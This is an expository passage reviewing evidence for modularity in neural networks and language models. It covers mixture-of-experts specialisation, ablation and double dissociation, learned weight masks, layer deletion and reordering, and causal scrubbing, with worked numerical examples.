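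Rossigneux and Haroun are more pessimistic, concluding that forcing weights into clusters reduces accuracy and does not give the groups meaningful roles. Their measurements, described earlier, only partly support the second claim. In related work, Sun and Guyon report that systems with several parallel modules performed better when the modules specialised well, but that training the whole system together was not enough to make them do so.

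### Experts in language models

Many large language models contain parts that are separate by design. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers consist of many small networks called *experts*, and a *router* sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Experts in the same layer have no connections to each other, but training determines what each one does, so these models can be used to test at large scale whether separate parts develop different functions.

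Early studies of multilingual models reported experts that mainly processed particular languages. More recent work on general models has found less specialisation by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across domains, and reviews other studies in which routing matched human categories only weakly.

*RouterInterp* (2026) takes the share of an expert's tokens that come from one part of a large collection of texts, such as computer code or medical papers, and divides it by that part's share of all tokens in the collection. If a tenth of all tokens come from code, an expert that receives a tenth of its tokens from code has a ratio of 1. Most ratios were close to 1 or below it. This could mean that the experts do not specialise, but *RouterInterp* proposes that each handles a set of unrelated, very narrow topics. An expert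 that processed only dates, for example, would receive tokens from news, code and medical papers, so its ratios could all be close to 1.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also looks for specialisation at a finer level than subjects, and describes experts as specialists in particular linguistic or semantic operations. It finds that experts are easier to interpret in models that send each token to a smaller share of them.

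Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, made a more detailed measurement on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 128 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. For each layer they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the layer's activity using a few features at a time from a set of about a million. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, and the autoencoder calculates each active feature's strength by multiplying this sum by fixed weights. Apart from a constant, the strength can therefore be divided exactly among the experts.

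This distinguishes the weight the router gives an expert from how much that expert contributes to a feature. Suppose the router gives two experts weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their unweighted outputs would activate a feature with strengths of 1 and 9. Their contributions are then 0.6 and 3.6, so the second expert supplies 86 per cent of the feature's strength. In one layer, the largest of the eight router weights averaged 23 per cent of the total, while the largest contribution to a feature averaged 51 per cent.

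Zhuo and colleagues say that an expert *dominates* a feature if its average share of the contributions to that feature is at least 20 per cent. Over half of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert, and 38 to 41 per cent of pairs of experts dominated no feature in common. They then used another language model to describe samples of each expert's features. One expert contributed mostly to features of Java code and another to features of web pages. Geometry also had a different expert from arithmetic and polynomials. Counting tokens by broad subject would have put Java and web pages under one heading, such as "code", and geometry, arithmetic and polynomials under another, such as "mathematics".

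This is much better evidence of differential contribution than the clusters in ordinary networks, but it concerns contributions to features rather than to the model's answers. The model might still be able to write Java without the expert that is the main source of the Java features, if other experts carried enough of the same information. Separating the experts also doesn't make their relations local across the whole model, because the layer adds their outputs and passes the sum to every later layer.

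## Evidence from damage: removing units and weights

Finding out whether Qwen3-30B-A3B needs its Java expert to write Java would require removing that expert and measuring how well the model still writes Java and does everything else. Ablation experiments like this test the criterion of differential contribution more directly than clustering does, because they measure effects on performance.

### Single ablation and double dissociation

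The simplest damage experiment removes one part at a time. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) applies this method to OLMoE, a language model with 16 layers of 64 experts, eight of which process each token. The experimenters set one expert's output to zero, left the router and the other experts unchanged, and measured accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair. They used the change in accuracy on each grammar task to measure the expert's importance for that task. Repeating this for every expert gave each one a profile of its importance across tasks.

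A large drop on one task is weak evidence that the removed part is specialised for that task. Suppose removing part A lowers accuracy on multiplication from 95 to 60 per cent but accuracy on addition only from 95 to 90. Part A may be specialised for multiplication, or multiplication may be the harder task and suffer more from any damage. If removing part B lowers addition to 60 per cent and multiplication only to 90, a difference in difficulty cannot explain both results. This pattern is a *double dissociation*, which Saha and colleagues call the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience.

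Drops on two tasks are hard to compare, because ten points on one may not be equivalent to ten points on the other. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a test of whether removing single attention heads or sublayers damages a language model's comprehension and production differently. The experimenters controlled for the severity of each removal by measuring how much it changed the model's next-token predictions. They still had to withdraw two measures, one because it depended on the choice of scale and the other because a term common to both scores explained the result.

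A double dissociation can avoid the problem of scale if we compare the two removals within each task. Removing A damages multiplication more than removing B does, and removing B damages addition more than removing A does. Both statements hold on any scale that keeps levels of performance in the same order.

### The value that replaces a part

An experimenter also has to decide what the removed part's activity should become. In the four-unit network from the first section, unit 1 carries the sum *a* + *b*. With inputs of 3 and 1, the network gives these outputs when we replace unit 1's activation and leave the other units alone:

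| Activation of unit 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the normal value | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5, if that is the unit's mean over many inputs | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 10, from an input with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4, from an input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 | 3 | 1 |

If a unit rarely outputs zero in normal use, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Some of the damage then comes from the unusual value rather than from the loss of the unit's information. Replacing the output with its mean is usually less extreme, though the mean may still be unusual in combination with the other units' activity. A value taken from another input is always one that the unit produces, but it supplies wrong information as well as removing the right information.

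In the last row of the table, the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same sum, so exchanging unit 1's activation between them changes neither output, even though both depend on that unit. Replacing a part's activation with its value from another input measures only what the part contributes to the difference between the two inputs.

### Clusters of units in networks with twenty tasks

In 2019 a team of neuroscientists used ablation on *recurrent networks*, in which units feed their activity back to one another over time. They trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with animals, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

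For each unit and task, the team measured how much the unit's activity varied across stimuli, then grouped units with similar profiles. One network had about 15 clusters. Removing them one at a time affected different families of tasks. One cluster mattered for responding in the opposite direction, while two others mattered for decisions about two different kinds of stimulus.

The clearest double dissociation came from two tasks that presented both kinds of stimulus and required the network to ignore one. Removing one group of units made the network fail when it had to judge the first kind, but left its other decisions intact. Removing a second group did the same for the second kind. A third group was active in both tasks, and removing it impaired all the decision tasks. The connections were consistent with these roles, since the first two groups inhibited each other and both sent signals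 to the third.

But networks could learn the tasks without forming these clusters. The team trained 256 networks with different settings, and the number of clusters depended most on the function that turns a unit's total input into its activation. Over 80 per cent of networks had more than five clusters when this function kept rising as the input grew, whereas about 80 per cent had only two, the fewest that the clustering method allowed, when it levelled off.

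Saha and colleagues later trained similar networks on 11 of the tasks and tried to dissociate the opposite-response task from the comparison of two stimuli. Their index of double dissociation rises with selective damage and falls with damage to the wrong task. For removal of units, it was 0.59 in networks with a rising function, but 0.00 in networks with the tanh function, which levels off. (Removing subspaces did dissociate the tasks in the tanh networks.)

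The order of training also affects whether units specialise. When the neuroscientists taught networks the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects what a network has already learned, most units took part in both of the tasks that required ignoring a stimulus. Two networks can therefore do the same tasks while only one has specialised units, so a dissociation in one network is limited evidence about others.

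### Learning which weights a task needs

Csordás and colleagues removed individual weights instead of units. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a *mask* on only one part of the original task. The mask is a list of zeros and ones that determines which weights to remove and which to keep.

Each weight *w*ᵢ has a number *l*ᵢ that sets the probability of keeping it, σ(*l*ᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*ᵢ)). The probability starts at 0.9. The training procedure works as follows:

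1. Draw a random mask, in which *b*ᵢ is 1 with probability σ(*l*ᵢ) and 0 otherwise.
2. Run the network on examples of the chosen task, with each weight multiplied by its *b*ᵢ.
3. Change each *l*ᵢ slightly to reduce the loss on the task plus a penalty, α × Σ*l*ᵢ.

The penalty pushes every probability down, so a weight is likely to survive only if the task needs it. Step 3 uses a smooth approximation to calculate the changes because a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful slope. At the end, Csordás and colleagues kept the weights with a probability above one half. They allowed only mask values of 0 and 1 because a mask that could rescale weights might change what the network computes.

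A mask identifies a set of weights that is sufficient to perform a task. To test whether the rest of the network can perform the task without them, Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask, removing exactly the weights it had kept.

Their test of specialisation used a network that could add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, which encouraged sharing, but their masks shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the layers next to the inputs and outputs. This is partly because multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Overlap was measured as the shared weights divided by all the weights in either mask, so even if multiplication had used every addition weight, the overlap would have been only 1/3.8, or about 26 per cent.

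They then tested each masked network on the other operation. A feedforward network, which passes signals in one direction, tended to perform the operation it still had. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, tended to give invalid answers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the two operations were more intertwined in the LSTM.

They tested reuse with a network that had to perform the same operation twice, adding *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*. Each pair had its own input and output units, but one set of hidden weights could have done both additions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

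| Weights kept | Feedforward: *a* + *b* | Feedforward: *c* + *d* | LSTM: *a* + *b* | LSTM: *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except that mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except that mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

The networks had learned addition twice, using separate sets of weights for different inputs and outputs. The second and fourth rows form an almost perfect double dissociation, even though both sets of weights do the same arithmetic. A dissociation between two tasks therefore does not imply that the network uses different operations for them.

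Csordás and colleagues think that networks fail to reuse weights because routing is hard to learn. To use a single adder for both pairs, a network would have to bring each pair to it in the same format and send each answer to the right place. Ordinary networks have to do this routing with the same kind of weights that transform the data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

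In another experiment, reusing weights would have been more useful. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, froze the weights it used, and then presented the same digits with their pixels rearranged. They repeated this for a series of arrangements. A new first layer could have undone each rearrangement and passed the result to the existing layers, but the network mostly used unfrozen weights until none were left.

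Csordás and colleagues also examined networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. After each network had learned all the commands, they trained a mask on a subset that lacked certain combinations. Although the subset contained enough information to work out every rule, the masked network performed poorly on the missing combinations. When the subset contained "jump" only on its own, the mask removed almost half of the LSTM's output-layer weights for the jump action. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had separate weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. Networks with masks trained on easy mathematics problems likewise performed worse on hard problems of the same type.

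This conclusion depends on which weights the mask keeps when more than one set would work. If a network has two sets of weights that can each solve the easy cases, the penalty favours keeping only one, and the one kept may be the one that does not generalise. The experiment shows that the network can solve the subset without some weights that the missing combinations need, but the intact network might ordinarily use those weights for both.

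In image classifiers, they trained a mask on every class except one. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which are also often pictured against a blue background.

### Damage to language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent experiment of this kind in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

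Each problem came in two versions with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the difference between the versions and affects the answer. For each task, they selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

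The model then did a different task, with the selected neurons set to the values they would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The double dissociation was clearest for language. Changing neurons selected for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks from other domains. Changing neurons selected for other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by less than half a point.

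Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with three replacement values. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. "Same" means other tasks from the domain for which they selected the neurons, and "other" means tasks from the remaining domains.

| Neurons selected for | Tasks | Value from the other version | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Same | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
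| Language | Other | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | Same | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Formal reasoning | Other | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | Same | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Physical reasoning | Other | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | Same | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Social reasoning | Other | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three methods cause more damage within a domain than outside it, but the size of the effect depends on the replacement value. Replacing the neurons for formal reasoning with their means lowers accuracy by a quarter as much as giving them misleading values, and for physical reasoning the loss is less than two points. Most of the damage in the main experiment therefore seems to come from giving the model wrong information. When the neurons only lose their information, the model still answers most questions correctly.

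The result for social reasoning is also less certain. Across the six models, removing the neurons selected for one social task lowered performance by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks from other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant. The damage is also less selective when Han and colleagues remove more neurons. Removing the top 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within the same domain and 16.6 points in other domains. The specialised neurons are a small group among many neurons that serve several domains.

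A domain is not a single module either. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of all the neurons selected for either one. If the two tasks' lists of neurons are equally long, roughly 23 per cent of the neurons on each list are also on the other, compared with about 6 per cent for tasks from different domains.

Han and colleagues argue that vocabulary alone does not explain the separation between domains, even though social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects. They point to GPT-2, an older model that represents such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. It separates language from the other domains but does not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. They also found that similarity between prompts does not fully explain which tasks share neurons.

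Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled the wording more closely. They looked for the connections that matter for each task in five models with up to eight billion weights. Instead of removing these connections, they kept them and gave all the others values from an altered input with a different answer. If *m* is the model's preference for the correct answer, the *faithfulness* of the connections is

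(*m* with only these connections intact − *m* on the altered input) / (*m* on the original input − *m* on the altered input)

For example, if the three values of *m* are 2, −4 and 4, the faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Kisako and colleagues also tested whether two tasks depended on the same connections by using the connections from one task to perform the other.

Arithmetic in digits and in words reportedly used similar connections, but calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and spelling out the same expression used different ones. The connections for working out which part of an expression to calculate first were also largely separate from those for finding the lowest grammatical unit in a sentence. These comparisons suggest that the connections a model uses depend more on the task than on the vocabulary of the input.

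Other results are less encouraging. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) selected units by how much more active they were on one kind of material than another. Removing the least active units also impaired performance, and removing units selected for mathematical and other demanding tasks impaired reasoning about other people's beliefs more than removing the units selected for that purpose. The selection method may be the reason, since a unit can respond strongly to a story about people without influencing the answer. Han and colleagues took that influence into account, but social reasoning was their weakest case too.

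### Redundancy and compensation

Ablating parts one at a time can miss a contribution entirely. Suppose *f* is a system's performance with only the named parts intact, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two parts *a* and *b*, define their *interaction* as

*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) + *f*(none)

| Relation between the parts | *f*(*a*, *b*) | *f*(*a*) | *f*(*b*) | *f*(none) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
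| Two copies of one function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both parts needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Each does half the work | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

If the two parts are copies of each other, removing either one alone has no effect, and an experimenter might conclude that neither does anything. If both parts are needed, removing either one reduces performance to zero, so each seems to account for all of the performance. The effects of removing each part alone add up to the total performance only in the last row.

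An interaction of zero naturally expresses Wimsatt's fourth condition, which requires that parts neither strengthen nor weaken each other's effects. This is an interpretation, since Wimsatt does not state the condition in terms of ablation. Whether the interaction is zero also depends on the scale used, a dependence Wimsatt accepted for amplifiers. In a chain of two amplifiers with gains of 2 and 3, where a plain wire with a gain of 1 replaces each removed amplifier, the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2 when gain is a ratio, but 15.56 − 6.02 − 9.54 + 0 = 0 in decibels.

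*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports what looks like redundancy among attention heads. The experimenters found sets of heads whose removal made a model's answers resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, with one set for a task about Cinderella and another for a task about a sandwich. In seven cases, the two sets shared some heads. Removing only the shared heads did not produce the impairment on either task, and neither did removing only the heads unique to one set.

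If we score normal answers as 1 and impaired answers as 0, the shared heads and the remaining heads of a set have an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. But the experimenters counted an answer as impaired when a classifier gave the impairment a probability above 0.5. If removing either group alone raised that probability from 0 to 0.4 and removing both raised it to 0.8, the effects would add up, but the interaction calculated from the scores would still be −1, suggesting redundancy.

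Parts can also compensate for each other without being copies. For example, unit 1 might pass on a positive number *x*, while unit 2 computes *x* minus unit 1's activation, and the output is the sum of the two. When *x* = 5, unit 1's activation is 5 and unit 2's is 0. Removing unit 1 raises unit 2's activation to 5, so the output stays the same. The interaction is negative, as it is for two copies, but in the intact network unit 2 contributes nothing.

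Language models can also partly compensate for damage. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that when they removed one attention layer, a later one often made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect and found it even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might be expected to cause it. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that the repair was usually incomplete and varied considerably between prompts. The models are not retrained in these experiments, and the later parts respond differently because their input has changed.

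A small effect from a single ablation is therefore poor evidence that a part does little. Removing pairs of parts would help, but OLMoE's 1,024 experts form 523,776 pairs, and some functions may have more than two copies. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a probability distribution over a network's units to infer how they contribute to a task, and uses it to measure how widely the network spreads the task over its units.

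### What a dissociation establishes

Compensation is one case of a more general problem that the neuropsychologist Martha Farah raised in 1994. Researchers who infer the structure of the mind from brain damage often assume that the undamaged parts continue to work as before, which she called the *locality assumption*. One of her counterexamples was a network that stored what things look like in one group of units and what they do in another. Damage to the visual units also impaired the network's knowledge of what living things do, because this knowledge depended on support from those units.

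Researchers can check this assumption in artificial networks by recording every unit before and after a removal. In a feedforward network, the layers before the removed part cannot change. Researchers can also hold later units at their original values to separate a part's direct effect from its effects through other parts. This only partly answers Farah's objection, because holding units fixed puts the network in another unnatural state.

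A year after Farah, the psychologist David Plaut obtained a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a network that had no separate modules for them. The network, which he had developed with Tim Shallice, used the meanings of written words to pronounce them, and both kinds of word shared its units and connections. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words more. Severe damage to another set of connections, which refined approximate meanings, impaired concrete words more because they depended more on that refinement. Plaut also found that equally severe lesions in the same place could have quite different effects, so comparing two individual cases may be misleading.

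Testing many lesions addresses the problem of individual cases. Han and colleagues tested 2,070 pairs of tasks and never evaluated a set of neurons on the task used to select it. Plaut's main point still stands, but his network did have two sets of connections with different jobs. It would be a mistake, though, to call them a module for abstract words and a module for concrete words. A double dissociation shows that two parts contribute differently to two tasks, in that network and under that kind of damage, so neither part can fully replace the other. It does not show what operation each part performs or whether its relations are local.

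*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows the same mistake in a system that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, an early processor with 3,510 transistors, and removed one transistor at a time to see whether it could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 kept all three games from starting. Removing some of the remaining 385 kept only one game from starting.

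If removing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong from working and removing another stopped only Space Invaders, the two would form a double dissociation, but neither would be specialised for a game. Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and the games happen to use different operations. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with an imaginary researcher who studies computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly discovers that a computer needs its video card to display an image, but not how the card produces the image.

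Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesion results could have been more meaningful if they had been able to isolate a single function, for example by making the processor repeat the same mathematical operation at every step. This is easier to do with a trained network, and the addition and multiplication tasks used by Csordás and colleagues come close. Social reasoning is more like a video game, since a problem about someone's feelings may require many operations that other problems also use. Researchers can get a better idea of what the parts do by comparing two tasks that differ in one operation, as Kisako and colleagues did when they had models either calculate an expression or spell it out.

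## Evidence from swapping, reordering and recombining parts

Ablation removes a part from a network. Experimenters can also move a part, replace it with a different one, or divide the whole network and recombine the pieces. These experiments come closest to Wimsatt's first three tests, which check whether a property persists when parts are rearranged, when their number changes, and when they are regrouped. No published study seems to apply his tests to neural networks by name, so matching an experiment to a test is an interpretation.

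### A rearrangement that changes nothing

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function exactly the same, so a perfect result on this test is not evidence of modularity. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) describes this as permuting hidden units and compensating in the next layer. A layer of 256 units has 256! possible orderings, a 507-digit number, and they all give the same outputs.

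The two-branch amplifier shows why this is uninformative. Sliding two of its amplifiers past each other on the workbench without unplugging any wires leaves the gain unchanged, because each amplifier still receives and sends the same signals. Unplugging one amplifier from each branch and exchanging them changes both the organisation of the parts and the gain. Relabelling hidden units resembles sliding the amplifiers, since each unit keeps all its connections. Every layered network passes this test, with or without modules, so the four-unit network was guaranteed to pass when its units moved with all their connections.

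A real test of swapping parts has to leave some connections in place. In an ordinary layered network, moving a layer usually fails simply because each layer's weights suit only the format of the previous layer's output. Residual connections largely remove this obstacle. Each block takes a running total as input and adds something to it, so blocks with inputs and outputs of the same size can be swapped.

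### Deleting and shuffling the blocks of an image classifier

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested this on a network of 54 blocks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. If y_{i−1} is the running total before block *i*, the block changes it to

y_i = y_{i−1} + f_i(y_{i−1})

Deleting block i means leaving out f_i, so that y_i = y_{i−1}. A 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, was trained for comparison. Neither network was retrained after being changed.

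Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its performance to chance. In the residual network, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the blocks that lower the image's resolution, where a deletion did modest harm. Deleting ten random blocks gave an error of around 20 per cent, and the error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted. Results were similar for a network of 66 blocks trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

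Veit and colleagues also exchanged randomly chosen pairs of blocks, leaving the resolution-lowering blocks in place. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, the share of all block pairs still in their original order minus the share in reversed order. For example, exchanging the middle two of four blocks reverses one of the six pairs, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6 ≈ 0.67. The error rose smoothly as the disorder increased.

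Their explanation is that a signal can either pass through each block or skip it, so *n* blocks provide 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half the paths intact, whereas deleting a layer from the VGG network breaks its only path. On this view, a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined.

A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that this way of counting paths is exact only if the blocks are linear. For example, suppose the running total is 3, block 1 adds 2, and block 2 adds the amount by which its input exceeds 4. Block 2 receives 5 and adds 1. If it received the 3 and the 2 separately, it would add nothing, so its contribution does not belong to either path alone. The experimental results are still valid, but they do not show that the network literally consists of independent paths.

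Deleting blocks is a reasonable counterpart of Wimsatt's test of size scaling. A residual network with fewer blocks still classifies, with somewhat higher error, much as a shorter chain of amplifiers still amplifies. The VGG network fails this test because removing a single layer leaves it useless as a classifier.

### Moving the layers of a language model

Language models also have residual connections. Most of these models are *transformers*, stacks of layers that each contain attention heads and a block of ordinary units. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely worsened the model's predictions.

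In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) compared the effects of deleting each layer in turn and swapping each pair of neighbouring layers. They tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, on text from a corpus of a million tokens. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers were more robust.

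Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was catastrophic in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Among the layers in between, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one of them. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations are commutative, though they call for further experiments.

In one proposal, the layers form four stages. The first combines tokens into words and names, the second builds up features of the text, the third turns these into predictions, and the last sharpens the predictions. Similarly, amplifiers in Wimsatt's mixed circuits were interchangeable within certain classes but not between them. However, the swaps distinguish only the first and last layers from the rest. Swapping neighbouring layers does little harm at the proposed boundary between the second and third stages, so the case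 for that boundary depends on other evidence, such as changes in how much attention heads contribute.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged many layers at once. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes or leaving it unchanged. They tested Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, on tasks including science questions, common-sense questions and mathematical word problems. They rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model's performance. The table orders their changes to the middle layers from least to most harmful by median score.

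| Change to the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Run them all on the same input, average the outputs, and repeat with the average as input | Least harm |
| Run them in random order | Slow decline as more layers are involved |
| Run them in reverse order | Worse than random order |
| Run them all on the same input once and average the outputs | Worse than reverse order |
| Skip them | Worse than running them once in parallel |
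| Replace them all with copies of the central layer | Falls quickly to guessing |

Order mattered most for the mathematical problems and the science questions, and much less for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In one example, the version with parallel layers set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Sun and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning depends on some operations happening before others. Their explanation is plausible, but the mathematical problems also require a long answer in which one wrong digit makes the result wrong, so any kind of damage to the model might lower its scores more on these problems.

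Tolerance for reordering varies between models. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, while Pythia-6.9B was more sensitive to changes in order. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied TabPFN-3, a 24-layer transformer that classifies the rows of a table after seeing some labelled rows. Reordering its layers made its predictions worse on average, as did replacing different layers with copies of a single one.

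Training can also make order useful. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a language model that sets the order of its layers separately for each problem. On sudoku and maze puzzles, the model used different orders for different strategies, and the researchers could make it use a particular strategy by imposing the corresponding order. Layer order is therefore part of how this model solves problems, but the result does not show how much order matters in models with a fixed layer order.

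### Trading places and standing in for each other

Two layers can do different jobs even if swapping them barely changes the output. Suppose block *f* adds a tenth of its input to the running total, and block *g* always adds 2. If the running total starts at 10, applying *f* then *g* gives 13, and applying *g* then *f* gives 13.2.

| Blocks, in order | Running total | Difference from the original result |
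|---|---|---|
| *f*, *g* (the original) | 10 → 11 → 13 | – |
| *g*, *f* | 10 → 12 → 13.2 | 0.2 |
| *f*, *f* | 10 → 11 → 12.1 | −0.9 |
| *g*, *g* | 10 → 12 → 14 | 1 |

Exchanging the two blocks hardly changes the result, even though they perform different operations. With *f* first, the result is y + f(y) + g(y + f(y)). With *g* first, it is y + g(y) + f(y + g(y)). Both blocks contribute in either order, and the results differ only because each block's output depends on what the other has added. When this dependence is weak, order matters little, however different the blocks are. Replacing one block with a copy of the other, however, removes the replaced block's contribution.

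Wimsatt's condition of intersubstitution covers both rearranging parts and exchanging them for equivalent ones. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measures the effect of each separately in language models. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the original probability of each possible next token and *q* is the altered one. If the original model gives two words equal chances, the divergence is about 0.02 when the altered model gives them 60 and 40 per cent, and about 0.09 when it gives them 70 and 30 per cent.

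*Interchange* swaps the weights of two layers. *Replacement* copies one layer's weights over the other's, and Garcia counts whichever direction does more harm. In every model he tested, interchange changed the predictions no more than replacement did. The gap grew as two Pythia models were trained, as we would expect if their layers came to contribute different things without becoming much more sensitive to order. Other explanations are possible, because the measurements do not identify what any layer does.

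The choice of test also affects which layers seem dispensable. When Garcia used each measure to choose layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, the model's predictions worsened several times as much with replacement as with interchange. The two measures did equally well in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Layers with similar activity are not necessarily interchangeable. Deleting the layer of Qwen3-8B chosen by similarity of activity raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the layer chosen by interchange.

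Replacement is the more relevant test for the criterion of differential contribution, because it shows whether one part can stand in for another. Sun and colleagues ran an extreme version, replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one. This would have changed nothing if the middle layers had all computed the same function, so Sun and colleagues were right to conclude that the layers perform different functions.

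The collapse shows that the layers differ, but its size doesn't show how specialised they are. Skipping the same layers also removes their contributions, yet it did much less harm than replacing them with copies of the central layer. Most of the harm from replacement must therefore come from applying the central layer too many times. Sun and colleagues found that this repetition pushes the activity outside the range that the middle layers share.

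### Exchanging activations that should be equivalent

Experimenters can also leave all the weights unchanged and swap activations between inputs. A hypothesis about what information each part of a network carries implies which inputs should be equivalent for that part. For example, if a part carries only the sum of two numbers, its activations on (3, 1) and (2, 2) should be interchangeable.

*Causal scrubbing*, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, turns this idea into a test:

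1. Write the hypothesis as a small diagram of the computation, and match each step with a part of the network.
2. For each part, group together the inputs on which the hypothesis gives that step the same value.
3. Run the network on one input, but replace the part's activation with its activation on another input from the same group.
4. If the hypothesis calls a part irrelevant, take its activation from any input at all.
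5. Check whether the behaviour that the hypothesis should explain stays the same.

Exchanges like the one in step 3 are *interchange interventions*, a method Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. Their method also allows exchanges between inputs from different groups, where the hypothesis must predict how the output will change.

The four-unit network from the first section provides an example. It returns its two inputs, *a* and *b*, but suppose we want to explain only which output is larger. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the outputs are 3 and 1, so output 1 is larger. Here are three claims about the units, each with one exchange:

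| Claim | Activations taken from another input | New outputs | Is output 1 still larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units 3 and 4 carry whether *a* is greater than *b* | Units 3 and 4, from (9, 2) | 5.5 and −1.5 | Yes |
| Units 1 and 2 are irrelevant | Units 1 and 2, from (−6, −4) | −4 and −6 | Yes |
| Units 3 and 4 are irrelevant | Units 3 and 4, from (1, 5) | 0 and 4 | No |

The first two claims would hold under any exchange of their kind, because output 1 minus output 2 always equals unit 3 minus unit 4. A single exchange is enough to show that the third is false. If the behaviour to be explained were the exact outputs, the first two claims would also fail, since 5.5 and −1.5 are not 3 and 1.

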